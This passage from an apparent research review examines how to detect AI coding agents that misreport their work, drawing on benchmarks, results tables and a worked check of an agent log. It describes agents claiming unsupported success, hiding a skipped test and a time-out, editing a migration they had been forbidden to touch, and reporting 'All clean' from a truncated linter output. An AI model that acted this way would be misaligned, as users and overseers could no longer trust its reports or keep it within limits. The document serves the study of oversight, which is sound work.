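The simplest remedy is to tell the agent what its report must contain. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (Zhu, Xie et al., 2026) tested this on 100 invented tasks in which a tool had visibly failed, for instance because an attachment was missing or a test run had crashed. Six models wrote 3,600 responses, and human annotators checked them for claims of success that the models had no evidence for. With an ordinary prompt, 22.8% of responses contained such a claim. An instruction not to make unsupported claims reduced this to 9.3%, and requiring four fields (status, evidence, limitation and next action) reduced it to 0.8%.

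In Report E, the staging time-out would naturally go in a limitation field. But the result may not hold for a long log, because most of the study's tasks had a single step, which made the failure easy to find. For the three models tested first, most errors came from tasks in which the user demanded one of a few fixed answers or asked the agent to hide the failure. With a neutral request, these models rarely claimed success falsely. The study also had no tasks in which the tool worked, so it can't show whether the four fields make agents too doubtful about real successes.

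Smyth and colleagues asked their agents to explain the scope of the review, and 80.4% of the incomplete reviews still came with a misleading report. A required field probably helps an agent report a failure it has just seen, but there is less evidence that it helps an agent report that it left work undone.

### Finding the decision in the log

The log may still contain what a report leaves out. When agents in *Unfinished-Bench* broke a rule from an internal document while under pressure to finish, the rule had appeared in a tool result in 99.1% of cases. But someone still has to find the omitted information. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgentMonBench, a set of three tests with 100 examples each, to measure whether a model can pick out the decisions that a user should check.

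- For SpecGAP, the researchers deleted several requirements from a software project's documentation. The model has to find behaviour in the code that the remaining text doesn't specify.
- For SilentSwap, they changed five behaviours in a project's code in ways that its existing tests did not detect. The model has to find where the code now departs from the documentation.
- For FeedbackTrace, they took real SWE-chat sessions and cut each log just before the user objected to something the agent had done. The model has to name the decision that most needs the user's confirmation and cite one or two log entries as evidence.

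Only FeedbackTrace involves agent logs. Some of its decisions are visible in the agent's messages to the user, so it tests reported events as well as unreported ones.

Sun and colleagues also tried organizing the evidence before the model reads it. A program that uses no language model splits the log into units, each with a user's request, the actions that followed and the agent's reply. It then groups the units by task and links related tasks in a graph. The table compares this version of the log with the chronological one on FeedbackTrace. The decision score is the average of two LLM judges' ratings, with 1 for naming the right decision and 0.5 for a partial match. The evidence score is the share of logs for which the model cited at least one of the right entries.

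| Model | Decision, plain log | Decision, graph | Evidence, plain log | Evidence, graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.513 | 0.508 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.480 | 0.493 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.460 | 0.485 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.443 | 0.518 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.420 | 0.505 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.415 | 0.480 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.378 | 0.480 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
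| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.258 | 0.280 | 0.34 | 0.37 |

The graph helped every model find the right entries, but it did not always help interpret them. GPT-5.6 Terra cited a correct entry in four more logs with the graph, but its decision score fell slightly, and a separate score for how well its evidence supported the decision fell from 0.588 to 0.565. With 100 logs, changes this small could be due to chance. The two judges agreed on which models had improved, but their decision scores differed by more, on average, than the average gain from the graph.

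The graph helped more on SilentSwap. The average score for locating the changed lines rose from 0.41 to 0.56, though GPT-5.6 Sol got no better at explaining what had changed. On SpecGAP, the average score for identifying the missing requirements rose from 0.35 to 0.40, though DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did slightly worse.

Longer logs were harder. Three of the models cited a correct entry in 66.7% of the shortest third of logs and 42.2% of the longest third. The graph raised the figure for the longest third to 53.0%. The median log in that third was about 86,000 tokens, and many agents produce far longer logs.

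These scores may understate what current models can do, because the researchers ran the models with reasoning off or set low, and reasoning helped judges find omissions in medical notes. But the test is easier than real monitoring, because every log contains a decision worth raising and the researchers tell the model so in the prompt. The scores therefore don't measure false alarms.

The graph would probably not help much with the refund log. It groups a log's steps by user request, and the refund log contains only one request, so all eight steps would be in the same unit.

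### Checking Report E against the log

The method that worked best on medical notes, listing the important facts before looking for them, suits Report E better. The list has to draw on the user's instruction as well as on the agent's steps. A checker that has not yet seen the report might produce this:

| Fact | Where it comes from | In Report E? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent edited the refund module | Step 4 | Yes |
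| 42 tests passed | Step 6 | Yes |
| The agent skipped a test that had been failing | Steps 1, 5 and 6 | No |
| The agent edited a migration, which the user had forbidden, and restored it | The instruction and steps 2 and 3 | No |
| The staging check timed out without a result | Step 7 | No |

For this user, Report E therefore has a coverage of 4/12, the same as Summary B. The fourth row lists both the ban and the edit so that a report mentioning only the edit would not fully count.

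"Refunds fixed" is not on the list. The only source for it is the agent's own note, and a list that treated such notes as facts would approve any report that repeated them. A separate check of the report's claims should flag that sentence as unsupported. This report would pass both checks:

> Report F: I edited the refund module, and 42 of the 43 tests pass. I skipped the other one, which had been failing. The staging check timed out, so I don't know whether refunds work there. I also edited a migration, against your instructions, and restored it.

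Ordinary programs could build much of the list, just as Smyth and colleagues used one to work out which files an agent had seen. One program could compare the results of each test in steps 1 and 6 and find the one that went from failing to skipped. Another could search the tool calls for any edit to the migrations folder. Comparing the code before and after would miss the edit, because the agent restored the migration. Neither program would overlook a line because the log was long. A language model would still have to work out from the user's message which folders are off limits, and judge which of the remaining events matter.

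A model listing the events in a log of hundreds of thousands of tokens will probably miss some, given how quickly the FeedbackTrace scores fell with length. It could read the log one part at a time, but some facts, such as that the skipped test never ran again, depend on the whole log. The checker also has to read the complete stored log. If it reads only what remained in the agent's context after compaction, its list may omit the same facts that the report omits.

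Some facts never enter the log. In one of the SWE-chat cases, an agent ran a program that checks code for errors and kept only the closing line of the output, which gave the number of files checked and showed that no fixes had been applied. The agent then reported "All clean." A later check found a formatting error, and the same closing line can appear even when the program has found problems. A list of facts from that log could not have included the error, but it could have included the command that discarded the rest of the output, so the user would at least have known that "All clean" was based on a single line.
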